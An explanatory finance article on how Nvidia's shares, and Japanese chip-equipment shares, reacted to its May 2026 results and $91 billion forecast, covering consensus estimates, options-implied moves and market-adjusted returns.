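# How markets reacted to Nvidia's May 2026 earnings and $91 billion forecast

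## How forecasts, expectations and share prices are connected

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips and computer systems for artificial intelligence. On 20 May 2026 it reported record revenue of $81.6 billion for the three months to 26 April and forecast about $91 billion for the following three months. Both figures were higher than analysts had expected on average. Nvidia's shares still fell, while shares of Japanese companies that make machines for the chip industry, including Tokyo Electron and Advantest, rose sharply the next day. Investors watch Nvidia's results because a large part of the world's spending on AI goes to Nvidia. A few ideas from finance help explain how much investors can learn about that spending from one company's results, and about those results from a day's share prices.

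### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia's main product is the accelerator, a chip that performs the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. The company started out in graphics chips for personal computers and now also sells networking equipment, software, AI models and complete computer systems, as Fortune (2026) noted. In the results Nvidia (2026) published on 20 May, data centers brought in $75.2 billion, or 92% of revenue. Computing products accounted for $60.4 billion of that, and the networking that links them accounted for $14.8 billion. The remaining $6.4 billion came from PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and similar devices.

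About half of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The rest comes from smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, from industrial and other businesses, and from governments. Many of these customers buy through distributors or manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Three direct customers accounted for more than half of revenue (21%, 17% and 16%), according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Nvidia also finances some of the demand for its products. In the same quarter, it invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including developers of AI models that may use its chips through the cloud.

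Hyperscalers treat data centers and the chips in them as capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets, and spread the cost over several years in their accounts. Nvidia books the whole sale at once, so a change in its customers' plans shows up in its revenue quickly and at full size. This is the main reason investors use its quarterly figures to gauge the AI infrastructure investment cycle, the rise and possible later fall of spending on data centers, chips and power for AI.

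Chip-equipment makers, which sell the machines for making or testing semiconductors, are a step further from that spending. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, and those manufacturers and their suppliers buy the machines. Strong sales at Nvidia can lead to orders for Tokyo Electron or Advantest, but only if one of those companies decides to add capacity.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 26 January 2026. The first quarter ended on 26 April and the second on 26 July. When Nvidia published its second-quarter forecast on 20 May, more than three weeks of that quarter had already passed. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, so its fourth quarter will run for 14 weeks instead of 13. At an unchanged weekly rate of sales, the extra week would add nearly 8% to that quarter's revenue.

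### Guidance, consensus and what the price already contains

Guidance is a company's own published estimate of its results for the coming quarter. Nvidia gives its guidance under the heading "Outlook", as a midpoint with a margin around it. In May the midpoint was $91.0 billion and the margin was 2% either way, giving a range of about $89.2 billion to $92.8 billion. Nvidia said the forecast assumed it would earn nothing in the quarter from data center computing products in China.

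The consensus estimate is the average of analysts' published forecasts. It varies slightly between data providers because each collects forecasts from a different set of analysts. A result or forecast above the consensus is called a beat. Nvidia's first-quarter revenue was a beat, at about 3% above the $79.2 billion average that Fortune gave.

A company's shares do not have to rise when its results beat forecasts. A share is a claim on the company's future profits, and its price already reflects what buyers and sellers expect those profits to be. News that investors expected is therefore priced in and gives them no reason to pay more. The price moves in response to the gap between the news and their expectations.

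*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) measured this effect by comparing profits with analysts' average forecasts in 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies of the Dow Jones Industrial index, from 1989 to 1993. After allowing for the market's own movement, shares gained an average of 0.97% on the day when profit exceeded the forecast by more than 2.5%, and lost 0.68% when it fell short by more than 2.5%. Results close to the forecast moved the shares by less than 0.1%. The shares that gained on good news had already risen by 1.0% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, because investors had worked out, or guessed, a good part of the news before the company published it.

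MacKinlay used the average of analysts' forecasts as a stand-in for what the market expects. For a company like Nvidia, that average is probably too low. Managers have a reason to guide cautiously, because missing their own forecast embarrasses them and exceeding it does them little harm. Analysts tend to keep their published estimates near the guidance. Investors who have watched the company exceed its forecasts expect more, and traders call this higher, unpublished figure the whisper number. Nvidia can exceed its guidance by a wide margin. For the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, well above the top of its own range. The average is probably also low because of how it is calculated. It counts every analyst equally and may include estimates that are weeks old, whereas the share price changes with every trade and is influenced most by whoever is trading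 the most money.

A hypothetical example shows how a company's shares can fall even when it beats analysts' forecasts. Suppose investors pay 20 times the profit per share they expect over the next year. Analysts' published forecasts average $2.30, but the company has beaten forecasts several times, so investors privately expect $2.50 and the shares trade at $50. The company then publishes good results and guidance, and everyone now expects next year's profit to be about $2.42 per share. That is above the analysts' average but below what investors expected, so the shares fall to about $48.40.

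| | Expected profit per share | Share price at 20 times profit |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus before the report | $2.30 | $46.00 |
| Investors' real expectation before the report | $2.50 | $50.00 |
| Everyone's expectation after the report | $2.42 | $48.40 |

The new figure beats the consensus by 5%, but the shares fall by 3.2%. Suppose they had risen from $46 to $50 over the previous month as hopes grew. Someone who held them throughout is still 5% better off, which matches the size of the beat. The good news did raise the price, but the rise came before the report and went slightly too far. The multiple of 20 can also change. If the report persuaded investors that growth was close to its peak and they would now pay only 19 times profit, the price would drop to about $46, a fall of 8% from $50, even if no one forecast profit below $2.42.

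This explanation is perhaps too convenient. Nobody can observe investors' real expectations directly, so after any fall a commentator can say that they "must have" hoped for more. The claim is credible only with evidence from before the report, such as a steep rise in the shares, surveys of investors, or option prices.

### When the news reaches the market

US exchanges hold their regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern time. *Extended-Hours Trading*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes trading outside those hours as extended-hours trading; the part after the close is after-hours trading. Nvidia publishes its results after the close, and on 20 May its managers took analysts' questions on a call that began at 5 p.m. The first reaction therefore came in the after-hours session, when fewer people trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Warns Investors of Risks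 Associated With Extended-Hours Trading* lists the consequences as larger swings, a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and prices that may not match those of the regular session. An after-hours move shows only the initial reaction, and most researchers would measure the change from the close on Wednesday 20 May to the close on Thursday 21 May.

The time difference also affects how Asian markets react to Nvidia's results. After-hours trading on Nasdaq, which lists Nvidia, ends at 8 p.m. In summer, that is 9 a.m. the next day in Tokyo, when the Japanese market opens. Nasdaq had no overnight session in May; it plans to start one on 6 December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Moves To Nearly Round-The-Clock Trading With New 23/5 Schedule*. Traders in Tokyo on 21 May therefore had Nvidia's figures, the analysts' call and an after-hours price, but did not yet know how investors in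 New York would judge the results in a full day of trading.

### The move that option prices imply

Options give a rough measure, before a report, of how large a move traders expect. A call is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A put is the right to sell it at the strike. Take the invented company again, with its shares at $50 on the eve of the report, and suppose that a call with a strike of $50 costs $1.60 and a put with the same strike and date costs $1.40. The options-implied move is the cost of the pair divided by the share price:

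implied move = (call + put) ÷ share price = ($1.60 + $1.40) ÷ $50 = 6%

The cost of the pair reflects the move traders expect because the pair pays out the size of the move, whatever its direction. On the final day, one option is worthless and the other pays the difference between the share price and the strike. At a share price of $54 the call pays $4, and at $46 the put pays $4. Someone who owns both makes a profit only if the shares end above $53 or below $47. If traders expected an average move of more than $3, they would buy the pair and drive its price up; if they expected less, they would sell it. Leaving aside interest and the extra that sellers charge for taking on risk, the cost of the pair settles at the average move traders expect. By that measure, the fall to $48.40 was mild, about half the move the options had implied.

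The options also cover the ordinary trading days before they expire, so a more careful calculation subtracts the moves expected on those days. Suppose four trading days remain, and the shares typically move by 1.5% on each of the three ordinary ones. The squares of independent moves add up, so the move attributed to the report is roughly the square root of 6² − 3 × 1.5², or 5.4%.

An implied move is the expected size of a price change, without its direction. On 19 May the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported an implied move for Nvidia of about 6.5% up or down, and no one could tell from that figure alone whether traders were hopeful or afraid. An implied move is close to an average rather than a limit, and if moves follow a bell curve, about four in ten will be larger.

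### Taking out the market's own movement

Shares rise and fall together, and a chip company's shares may gain 3% on a day when the whole market is cheerful about something else. The market-adjusted return is an attempt to remove that common part:

market-adjusted return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return (its percentage price change) on the day in question, and M is the return of a broad share index on the same day. β (beta) is the number of percentage points the share usually moves when the index moves by one percentage point. α (alpha) is the share's average daily return when the index is unchanged, and is normally close to zero. Researchers estimate α and β by fitting a straight line to returns from an earlier period, typically about 120 to 250 trading days, that excludes the event. MacKinlay reserves the term "market-adjusted" for a simpler method that sets α to zero and β to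 one, which means subtracting the index's return from the share's. He recommends it only when there is no earlier period to estimate from.

The shortcut can mislead for chip shares. If a chip-equipment maker gains 8% on a day when the index gains 3%, subtracting the index's gain leaves 5%. But if the share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, the market's rise alone would predict a gain of 4.5%, leaving only 3.5% to be explained by something else.

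The formula cannot identify that cause. The remainder includes the effects of everything that moved the share that day without moving the market in the usual proportion. As EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* points out, it isolates one event only if no other important news fell in the same period. The formula also cannot separate the effects of different parts of the same announcement. On 20 May, Nvidia reported its revenue and guidance, announced $80 billion of additional share repurchases and raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share.

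Another problem arises when the event also moves the index. The Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, gives the most weight to shares with high prices. If a company makes up a tenth of an index and its shares rise by 10%, that alone lifts the index by 1%. With a β of 1.5, the formula then subtracts 1.5 percentage points of the company's own gain as if the wider market had caused it. The same thing happens on a larger scale when one piece of news lifts a whole industry.

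Chance is the last problem, and it may be the worst when judging a single day's trading. The precision of MacKinlay's average for companies with good news implies that, on an ordinary day, a single share strayed from its expected return by about 1.4% for reasons unrelated to earnings, which is more than the 0.97% that good earnings added. He could detect the effect because he averaged 189 such announcements, and he warned that a test on one event is unlikely to be useful. A dozen Asian technology shares rising on the same morning do not solve this, because they are largely responding to the same things and so provide far fewer than a dozen independent observations.

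## What investors expected before the report of 20 May 2026

By the spring of 2026, Nvidia had beaten analysts' revenue forecasts so often that another beat would have surprised almost nobody. *Nvidia Earnings Impact Tracker* (2026) lists the 17 quarterly reports from February 2022 to February 2026. Revenue exceeded the consensus in all 17, by 5.3% on average, but the shares rose the next day after nine reports and fell after eight. Trefis' *How Will NVIDIA Stock React To Its Upcoming Earnings?* (2026) covers 20 reports and counts ten rises and ten falls. The published consensus is therefore only a starting point for working out what investors wanted to hear on 20 May.

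### The previous eight reports

The table shows revenue in billions of dollars. Each forecast is the midpoint Nvidia had published about three months earlier. The consensus is calculated from the size of the beat in the *Nvidia Earnings Impact Tracker*.

| Date of report | Nvidia's own forecast | Consensus | Actual revenue | Beat over consensus | Shares the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 6.0% | +9.3% |
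| 28 August 2024 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 4.5% | −6.4% |
| 20 November 2024 | 32.5 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 5.8% | +0.5% |
| 26 February 2025 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 3.1% | −8.5% |
| 28 May 2025 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 1.9% | +3.3% |
| 27 August 2025 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 1.5% | −0.8% |
| 19 November 2025 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 3.7% | −3.2% |
| 25 February 2026 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 2.9% | −5.5% |

The consensus was never as much as 3% above Nvidia's own forecast, so analysts kept their published estimates close to the guidance. Revenue then exceeded the forecast by between 2.5% and 8.5%, with an average of 4.2% over the last four reports. In February, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the quarter ending in April. An investor who added 4.2% to that would have expected $81.3 billion, and the actual figure was $81.6 billion.

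The size of the beat did not reliably predict how the shares moved the next day. The largest beat, in May 2024, came before the largest rise, but a beat of almost the same size in November 2024 was followed by a move of only half a percent. The small beat of May 2025 was followed by a gain. This is partly because each report also contains a new forecast, which investors usually care about more.

Nvidia's February 2026 report shows most clearly that beating the consensus did not guarantee a rise in the shares. The company forecast $78.0 billion, about 7% above the $72.8 billion that analysts expected at the time, according to Newsquawk's *EARNINGS PRIMER*, a preview for traders. The shares still fell 5.5% the next day, their worst loss since April 2025. AP attributed the fall partly to investors being used to such results from Nvidia, and noted growing worries that customers might cut their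 spending if they could not earn it back. If a 7% margin was not enough in February, there was little reason to expect a smaller one to be enough in May. A forecast 7% above the May consensus would have been about $93 billion.

News outlets disagreed about how many earnings reports in a row had been followed by a fall in Nvidia's shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s What Could Make Nvidia Stock Pop Tonight* (2026) said four, while CNBC's *Here’s how Nvidia has traded each of the last 16 quarters* said three. Closing prices support CNBC's count. The shares rose 3.3% after the May 2025 report, so the run began in August 2025 and stood at three before the 20 May report. The next day the shares closed at $219.51, down from $223.47 (StatMuse, 2026), which extended the run to four. Kawa's *What Wall Street’s saying about Nvidia’s Q1 results* also gave a count of four afterwards.

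A run of three is weak evidence in any case. A fair coin lands the same way three times in a row fairly often, and the 0.8% fall in August 2025 was well within the ordinary daily deviation of about 1.4% for the large companies in MacKinlay's study.

The pattern looks stronger over a few weeks. According to E*TRADE's *Great (earnings) expectations* (2026), the shares were below their pre-report price five trading days after six of the seven reports from August 2024 to February 2026, and in all six cases they were still below it after 20 trading days. They had been higher 20 trading days after 60% of the 53 earlier reports. Over the same two years the shares more than doubled, from a closing low of $98.91 in August 2024. Most of that gain must have come later, in the weeks before the next report, which fits the idea that investors bid the shares up in advance and the results only confirmed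 what they had paid for. Seven reports is a small sample, though, and some of the falls had other causes.

### The shares from February to May

One of those falls came after the February report. The shares closed at $195.56 on 25 February, shortly before Nvidia published its results, according to Marketlog's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026). They dropped 5.5% the next day and kept falling as the US and Israeli attacks on Iran pulled down the whole market. ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026* (2026) puts their lowest close of the year at $165.17, on 30 March. Most of the decline therefore came after the first day.

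The recovery was quick but uneven. According to daily prices from Stock Alarm (2026), the shares gained 13% between 1 and 15 April. They closed at $216.61 on 27 April, lost 8% in the next three days, and were down to $196.50 on 5 May. They then rose for seven trading days in a row, gaining 20% in total, to a record close of $235.74 on 14 May.

| Date (2026) | Closing price | Event |
|---|---|---|
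| 25 February | $195.56 | Last close before the February report |
| 30 March | $165.17 | Lowest close of the year |
| 27 April | $216.61 | Peak of the April rally |
| 5 May | $196.50 | Start of seven daily gains |
| 14 May | $235.74 | Record close |
| 19 May | $220.61 | Low point of the pullback before the report |
| 20 May | $223.47 | Last close before the May report |

Nvidia's shares gained 10.4% over the 20 trading days up to the report. *Für Nvidia dürfte es schwer werden*, a German preview published by dpa-AFX that morning, compared a four-week gain of the same size with an average of 7.7% before the previous four reports. It called the market more euphoric than in recent quarters. In MacKinlay's study, companies with good news had gained only 1.0% over 20 days, after adjusting for the wider market. Nvidia's 10.4% is not adjusted this way, and chip shares were rising sharply at the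 time. The run-up therefore shows that investors were hopeful about AI and chips, but it overstates how much they expected from this report in particular.

Nvidia's share price was already below its peak when the company reported. It fell 5.2% between the record close and 20 May, in a pullback that affected the whole market.

Nvidia's shares had also lagged the rest of its industry. CNA reported on 19 May that they were up about 19% since the start of the year, compared with 8% for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and 57% for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies. Nvidia is part of the chip index, so the other members had on average gained more than 57%.

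The gap has at least two possible explanations, and the price figures cannot distinguish between them. Investors may have had more modest hopes for Nvidia than for other chip companies, which would have made them easier to please. Analysts' notes collected by Newsquawk give this some support. Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank, wrote that the shares had become cheaper relative to profits because investors worried about competition and the cost of the memory in Nvidia's products. Morgan Stanley thought that Nvidia could "only do so much" on one earnings call to ease such long-term concerns. If those concerns were holding the shares back, a strong quarter would not necessarily lift them, because investors already expected one. Alternatively, investors may have found the AI boom's newer beneficiaries more exciting, having already bid Nvidia up in earlier years.

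### Published estimates and the higher bar

Most averages of analysts' revenue forecasts for the quarter that ended in April were close to $78.9 billion. MarketBeat (2026) gave an average of $78.4 billion about a week before the report, Newsquawk gave $78.8 billion, and CMC Markets, a broker, gave $78.85 billion. Fortune gave the highest average, $79.2 billion. Analysts expected adjusted profit of about $1.75 to $1.78 per share, more than double the 81 cents of a year earlier.

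The two profit figures behind that growth rate are not quite comparable. From this quarter on, Nvidia counted the cost of paying employees in shares as an expense in its adjusted profit, which lowers the new figure. The old figure was unusually low because it included a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip the company had designed for China (Nvidia, 2025). Revenue is a cleaner comparison, and it was expected to grow by about 79%.

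The forecast for the quarter ending in July mattered more to investors. Average estimates for it ranged from about $86.8 billion to $87.1 billion. Newsquawk also printed an average of $96.78 billion, but this is probably a misprint for $86.78 billion. Fortune reported that the highest single estimate in Bloomberg's data was $96 billion. 24/7 Wall St. gave a lower consensus range of $82 billion to $85 billion, perhaps based on older estimates.

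The spread up to $96 billion is wide for a quarter that was already more than three weeks old. Different assumptions about China may explain some of it. KeyBanc, another investment bank, estimated that Chinese approval of Nvidia's H200 chip could support $13 billion to $14 billion of revenue, but expected Nvidia to leave this out of its forecast, as it had in February. An analyst who included even part of that revenue would have had a much higher estimate than the others.

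The best evidence of what investors expected comes from two banks that talk to them. William Beavington of Jefferies put the "buy-side" forecast for the July quarter at $91.5 billion, dpa-AFX reported. The buy side is the asset managers, pension funds and hedge funds that trade the shares, as opposed to the bank analysts whose estimates make up the consensus. UBS, in notes collected by Newsquawk, put investors' targets at about $90 billion to $91 billion and expected Nvidia's forecast to be at least that high. For the April quarter, UBS expected revenue of about $81 billion, close to what the simple calculation from past beats would suggest.

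| | Quarter ended April | Quarter ending July |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | about $78.9 billion | $86.8–87.1 billion |
| UBS's view of investors' targets | – | $90–91 billion |
| Buy-side forecast, according to Jefferies | – | $91.5 billion |
| Highest analyst's estimate in Bloomberg's data | – | $96 billion |

So investors were probably expecting a forecast $3 billion to $4.5 billion above the published average. Both banks published their figures before the report, so neither could have chosen them to explain the result. But the figures are secondhand, and neither bank said in its preview how many investors it had asked or how widely their answers varied. The fund managers who talk to a bank about Nvidia may also be more optimistic about it than other investors. RBC, a Canadian bank, reached a similar level using a different method. It expected Nvidia's results and forecast to exceed the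 consensus by 3% to 5%, as they had in the previous three quarters, which implies a forecast of about $89.6 billion to $91.4 billion for the July quarter.

Almost all the analysts were positive. All eight banks in Newsquawk's preview recommended the shares, and seven had just raised their price targets (the prices they expected the shares to reach, typically within a year). The targets ranged from $250 to $350, and the lowest was 12% above the closing price on 20 May. Culper Research was the one prominent dissenter. It announced on 13 May that it was betting against Nvidia because of the company's exposure to China.

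Much of the good news about demand was also public. The four largest hyperscalers had announced capital spending of about $700 billion for 2026, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said at the company's GTC conference that he saw at least $1 trillion of demand for its Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. Investors could factor both figures into Nvidia's share price weeks before the report.

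### Valuation and weight in the indexes

Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, worth about $5.4 trillion. CMC Markets put the shares at 45 times earnings and 25 times sales, and argued that this left little room for results that only matched forecasts. Barron's had called the shares cheap at the same price.

The difference lies mainly in which year's profit one uses. The multiple of 45 rests on the $4.90 per share that Nvidia earned in the fiscal year that ended in January. For the current year, analysts expected $8.31 in Newsquawk's figures, and for the next year $11.26:

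$223.47 ÷ $8.31 ≈ 27

$223.47 ÷ $11.26 ≈ 20

At 20 times expected profit, the shares looked reasonable only if Nvidia went on to earn that profit. The price therefore depended on growth well beyond the quarter that Nvidia was about to forecast. Analysts expected revenue of $369.5 billion for the full fiscal year. Subtracting their estimates for the first two quarters leaves about $204 billion for the last two, or an average of $102 billion per quarter. Even allowing for the extra week in the fourth quarter, analysts had already assumed that revenue would keep rising steeply after July.

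Nvidia was so large that its results mattered even to people who had never chosen to own its shares. It made up about 8.0% of the S&P 500 and 13.75% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. A 6.5% move in Nvidia would by itself have moved the S&P 500 by about 0.5% and the Nasdaq 100 by about 0.9%. On the day after Nvidia's February report, the S&P 500 fell 0.5% even though seven shares in the index rose for every three that fell. AP calculated that Nvidia alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss.

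### What traders paid for options

On 19 May, CNA reported that options prices implied a 6.5% move in Nvidia's shares in either direction, citing the analytics firm Option Research & Technology Services (ORATS). A move of that size would change Nvidia's market value by about $355 billion, more than roughly nine in ten S&P 500 companies were each worth. From the closing price on 20 May, it would have taken the shares up to about $238, a new record, or down to $209.

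Other estimates of the move were lower. CNBC gave 5.9%, after the cost of options had peaked the previous Friday and then eased. LPL Financial, a US brokerage, gave 5.5%, and CMC Markets quoted a range of $12 either way for the week, which is about 5.4%. Such estimates normally differ because the cost of options changes from hour to hour, analysts choose different expiry dates, and not all of them subtract the moves they expect on ordinary days.

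"I think investors have become complacent about AI/capex [capital spending]," said Matt Amberson, who founded ORATS. Options implied a 6.5% move, up from 5.6% before the February report but below Nvidia's average past move of 7.6%, so traders did seem to be underestimating the risk.

But the comparison depends heavily on which average is used. Over the last 16 reports in the *Nvidia Earnings Impact Tracker*, the mean next-day move, ignoring direction, is 6.6%, but the median is only 4.6%. Most of the gap comes from three rises (14% in February 2023, 24% in May 2023 and 16% in February 2024), when investors were first learning how much Nvidia would make from AI. Over the last four reports the mean was 3.2%. Compared with that, 6.5% looks high. Amberson may have been right that investors were complacent about AI spending, but the option prices are weak evidence for it. A company worth $5.4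 trillion, with dozens of analysts tracking its orders, may be less likely to jump 24% in a day than it was in 2023.

The same few jumps help explain why options so often seem too expensive. According to CNBC, the move implied by options had been larger than the actual move after 14 of the previous 20 reports and six of the last seven. CNBC put the average implied move at 6.7% and the average actual move at 4.6%, though the second figure looks more like a median than a mean. A few very large moves raise the mean, and the price of options with it, so most moves are smaller than options imply. A trader who sold options before every report would have made money most of the time but lost a great deal in May 2023.

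Traders' leanings can be seen in the skew, the difference in price between calls and puts whose strikes are about equally far from the current share price. Puts usually cost more because shareholders buy them as insurance. Chris Murphy of Susquehanna, a firm that trades options on its own account, told Reuters (in a report carried by CNA) that Nvidia's skew had shifted toward calls. He said bets on rising prices across technology shares had gone from a five-year low in March to a five-year high by mid-May. The skew is better evidence of optimism than the implied move because it shows what people would pay for gains in particular.

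Murphy also pointed to one large trade on Monday 18 May. Someone bought 25,000 call spreads, expiring on 1 June, at $1.78 per share. The buyer of a call spread buys a call at one strike and sells another at a higher strike, which makes the bet cheaper but caps the payoff. This one would pay the most, over seven times its cost, if Nvidia rose about 16% to $260 within two weeks. At 100 shares per contract, the position cost about $4.5 million. That is small compared with the more than $30 billion of Nvidia shares traded that day, and the long odds suggest that most traders thought $260 unlikely. Scott Bauer, who runs a trading school, told CNBC that Nvidia's guidance would have to beat expectations by something like 50% for the shares to surge, and that he wanted to sell options and bet modestly on a fall.

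Traders were more cautious about other chip shares. They were buying protection and taking profits, both in individual companies and in funds that hold the whole sector. Those shares had risen far more than Nvidia's, so their owners had more gains to protect. Murphy described semiconductors as a crowded trade, meaning that many investors already held the same shares and might all try to sell at once. He thought traders would still pay for the chance of a further rise in Nvidia while they hedged or cashed in their gains on other chip shares.

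## The $91 billion forecast and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia forecast revenue of $91 billion for the July quarter, within the $90 billion to $91.5 billion range that large investors wanted, according to banks that talk to them. The shares closed 1.8% lower the next day, at $219.51. Commentators offered at least six reasons for the fall, but most look less plausible given when the price moved and what other chip shares did that day.

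### The terms of the forecast

The forecast of $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, left out data center computing sales in China. Nvidia also forecast an adjusted gross margin of 75.0%, plus or minus half a percentage point, meaning that about 75 cents of each dollar of sales would be left after the cost of making the products. With about $8.3 billion of operating expenses, which include research and administration, the forecast implies an adjusted operating profit of roughly $60 billion, up from $53.8 billion in the April quarter.

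Even the low end of the forecast range, $89.2 billion, was at least 2.5% above the consensus. CNA used LSEG data that put the consensus at $86.84 billion, while *Nvidia tells skeptical investors that AI is ready to go mainstream* (King, 2026) quoted Bloomberg data that put it at $87 billion.

Investors' private targets were harder to meet. BeInCrypto's *Jim Cramer Warns Nvidia Earnings May Not Be Enough* describes a survey of buy-side investors, distributed by JPMorgan, with a mean target of $89.71 billion for the July quarter. That is a little below the figures from UBS and Jefferies, and the three together leave little doubt that investors were looking for roughly $90 billion.

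| Measure of expectations for the July quarter | Amount ($ billion) | Nvidia's $91.0 billion compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, LSEG | 86.84 | +4.8% |
| Consensus, Bloomberg | 87 | +4.6% |
| Buy-side survey distributed by JPMorgan | 89.71 | +1.4% |
| UBS's view of investors' targets | 90–91 | 0% to +1.1% |
| Buy-side forecast, according to Jefferies | 91.5 | −0.5% |
| Highest analyst's estimate, Bloomberg | 96 | −5.2% |

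Measured against what investors seem to have wanted, then, the surprise was somewhere between slightly good and slightly bad.

The forecast was less impressive in percentage terms. It was $13 billion higher than February's forecast, which was itself $13 billion higher than November's, and equal dollar increases mean slower percentage growth. The May forecast was 11.5% above the revenue Nvidia had just reported, compared with 14.5% for the February forecast and 14% for the November one. Nvidia always forecasts cautiously, so all three figures understate the growth it went on to achieve, but they can still be compared with each other.

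### The revenue that investors probably had in mind

Nvidia had regularly exceeded its own forecasts, so few experienced investors would have expected it to report only $91 billion in August. They would have treated $92.8 billion, the top of the new range, as roughly the least it was likely to report.

Over the latest four quarters, revenue exceeded the forecast by 3.8%, 5.6%, 4.8% and 4.6%, an average of 4.7%. Applying that average to the new forecast gives:

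$91.0 billion × 1.047 ≈ $95.3 billion

The smallest and largest of the four margins give $94.4 billion and $96.1 billion. The method is crude, since Nvidia may not keep guiding as cautiously, but it worked well this time. Revenue for the quarter was $96.2 billion, according to Axios' *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026). Analysts' published estimates were much further off. By August their average had risen only to $92.16 billion, about 1% above Nvidia's forecast, according to Visible Alpha figures quoted by INDmoney (2026).

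### From Wednesday evening to Thursday's close

Nvidia's shares closed at $223.47 on 20 May. Accounts of after-hours trading differ, mainly because reporters checked the price at different times. Financial News' *NVIDIA's first-quarter revenue surges 85%... stock trades mixed after hours* (2026), published at 4:45 p.m. New York time, described the shares as moving both up and down. Kiplinger's live blog, *Nvidia Earnings* (2026), reported them down 0.6% a few minutes after 5 p.m., when the call with analysts had just begun, and down 0.7% about 40 minutes later. King's *Nvidia gets tepid reaction to forecast, boosts investor rewards* (2026), an early version of the article with Bloomberg's consensus, reported a fall of less than 1%.

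Others reported larger falls. The Straits Times' *$74.5 billion profit, $102 billion buyback* (2026) put the fall at 1.3% and CNA put it at 1.6%, but neither gave a time. Hyerczyk (2026) quoted $220.66, down 1.3%, at about half past midnight. Nasdaq's after-hours session had ended more than four hours earlier, so this may have been the last price of the evening. All these figures can be right, because the price can easily move by a percentage point within an hour or two when trading is thin.

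By morning, Nvidia's shares had recovered from the evening's fall. *NVDA Stock Turns Green In Premarket* (Malik, 2026) reported at 5:32 a.m. that they were up, and *US Stocks Pull Back* (Joaquim, 2026) reported that they were close to unchanged before the market opened.

Nvidia's shares opened Thursday's regular session at $222.29, only 0.5% below Wednesday's close. They traded between $217.93 and $227.40 during the day, according to Stoculator's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) NASDAQ* (2026). That 4.2% range was more than twice the size of the final loss. Much of the decline came in the first hour. The shares initially swung between gains and losses, according to AP's morning report, published by the Jamaica Gleaner as *US stocks drift after oil prices rise* (2026). By 10:25 a.m. they were down 2.0% at $219.02, according to Briefing.com's *NVIDIA moves lower after earnings* (2026). They closed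 near that price, at $219.51.

Although Nvidia's shares fell, the wider market recovered from a morning decline, and the S&P 500 closed 0.17% higher, the Nasdaq Composite 0.09% higher and the Dow Jones Industrial Average at a record, according to CommBank's *Wall Street ends slightly higher as investors watch Iran talks* (2026). Chip shares gained more, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index up 1.3% even with Nvidia's loss included, according to Briefing.com's closing report, *Stocks navigate choppy session as oil prices swing* (2026).

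### How large the fall was

Nvidia's shares fell $3.96, or 1.77%. On the 24.39 billion shares that StatMuse (2026) uses to calculate market value, this comes to about $96 billion. That is close to the $95 billion that Cerebras, an AI chip company that had gone public the week before, was worth at the end of its first day of trading.

For Nvidia, however, the move was small. Most estimates based on options prices put the expected move at 5.5% to 6.5%, and the actual change was about a third of that or less. If moves follow a bell curve, only about one in five would be that small.

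The market-adjusted return uses the formula given earlier, with α at zero. Nvidia's shares usually move by more than the market does, so a β of 1.5 is a reasonable assumption:

−1.77% − (1.5 × 0.17%) ≈ −2.0%

The choice of β hardly affects the result because the index barely moved. A β of 1 gives −1.9% and a β of 2 gives −2.1%.

Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 matters about as much. Nvidia makes up 8% of the index, so its fall lowered the index by about 0.14 percentage points. The other companies together therefore rose by about 0.34%. Nvidia's return was −2.3% after adjusting for that rise with a β of 1.5.

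Nvidia's shares did worse against the narrower group of other chip companies. Subtracting the chip index's 1.3% gain leaves a return of −3.1%. This figure may overstate how poorly Nvidia did if its forecast helped lift the other chip shares.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Nvidia's adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, β of 1.5 | +0.17% | −2.0% |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia, β of 1.5 | +0.34% | −2.3% |
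| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, simple subtraction | +1.3% | −3.1% |

None of these is far outside the normal range for Nvidia's shares. A typical daily move (one standard deviation) was about 2.4% over the 46 trading days through 20 May, based on closing prices listed by Stoculator. On 17 of those days the shares rose or fell by more than the 1.8% they lost on Thursday 21 May. A loss of that size would have been ordinary even if Nvidia had published nothing the evening before.

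### Priced in

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, gave the most common explanation in a note quoted by CNA, writing that another beat was "essentially priced in" and that investors still wondered whether the spending would last into 2027 and 2028. Kyle Rodda of the trading platform Capital.com told Kiplinger that the results were "a garden variety beat" and pointed out that the hyperscalers' own strong results had already signaled it.

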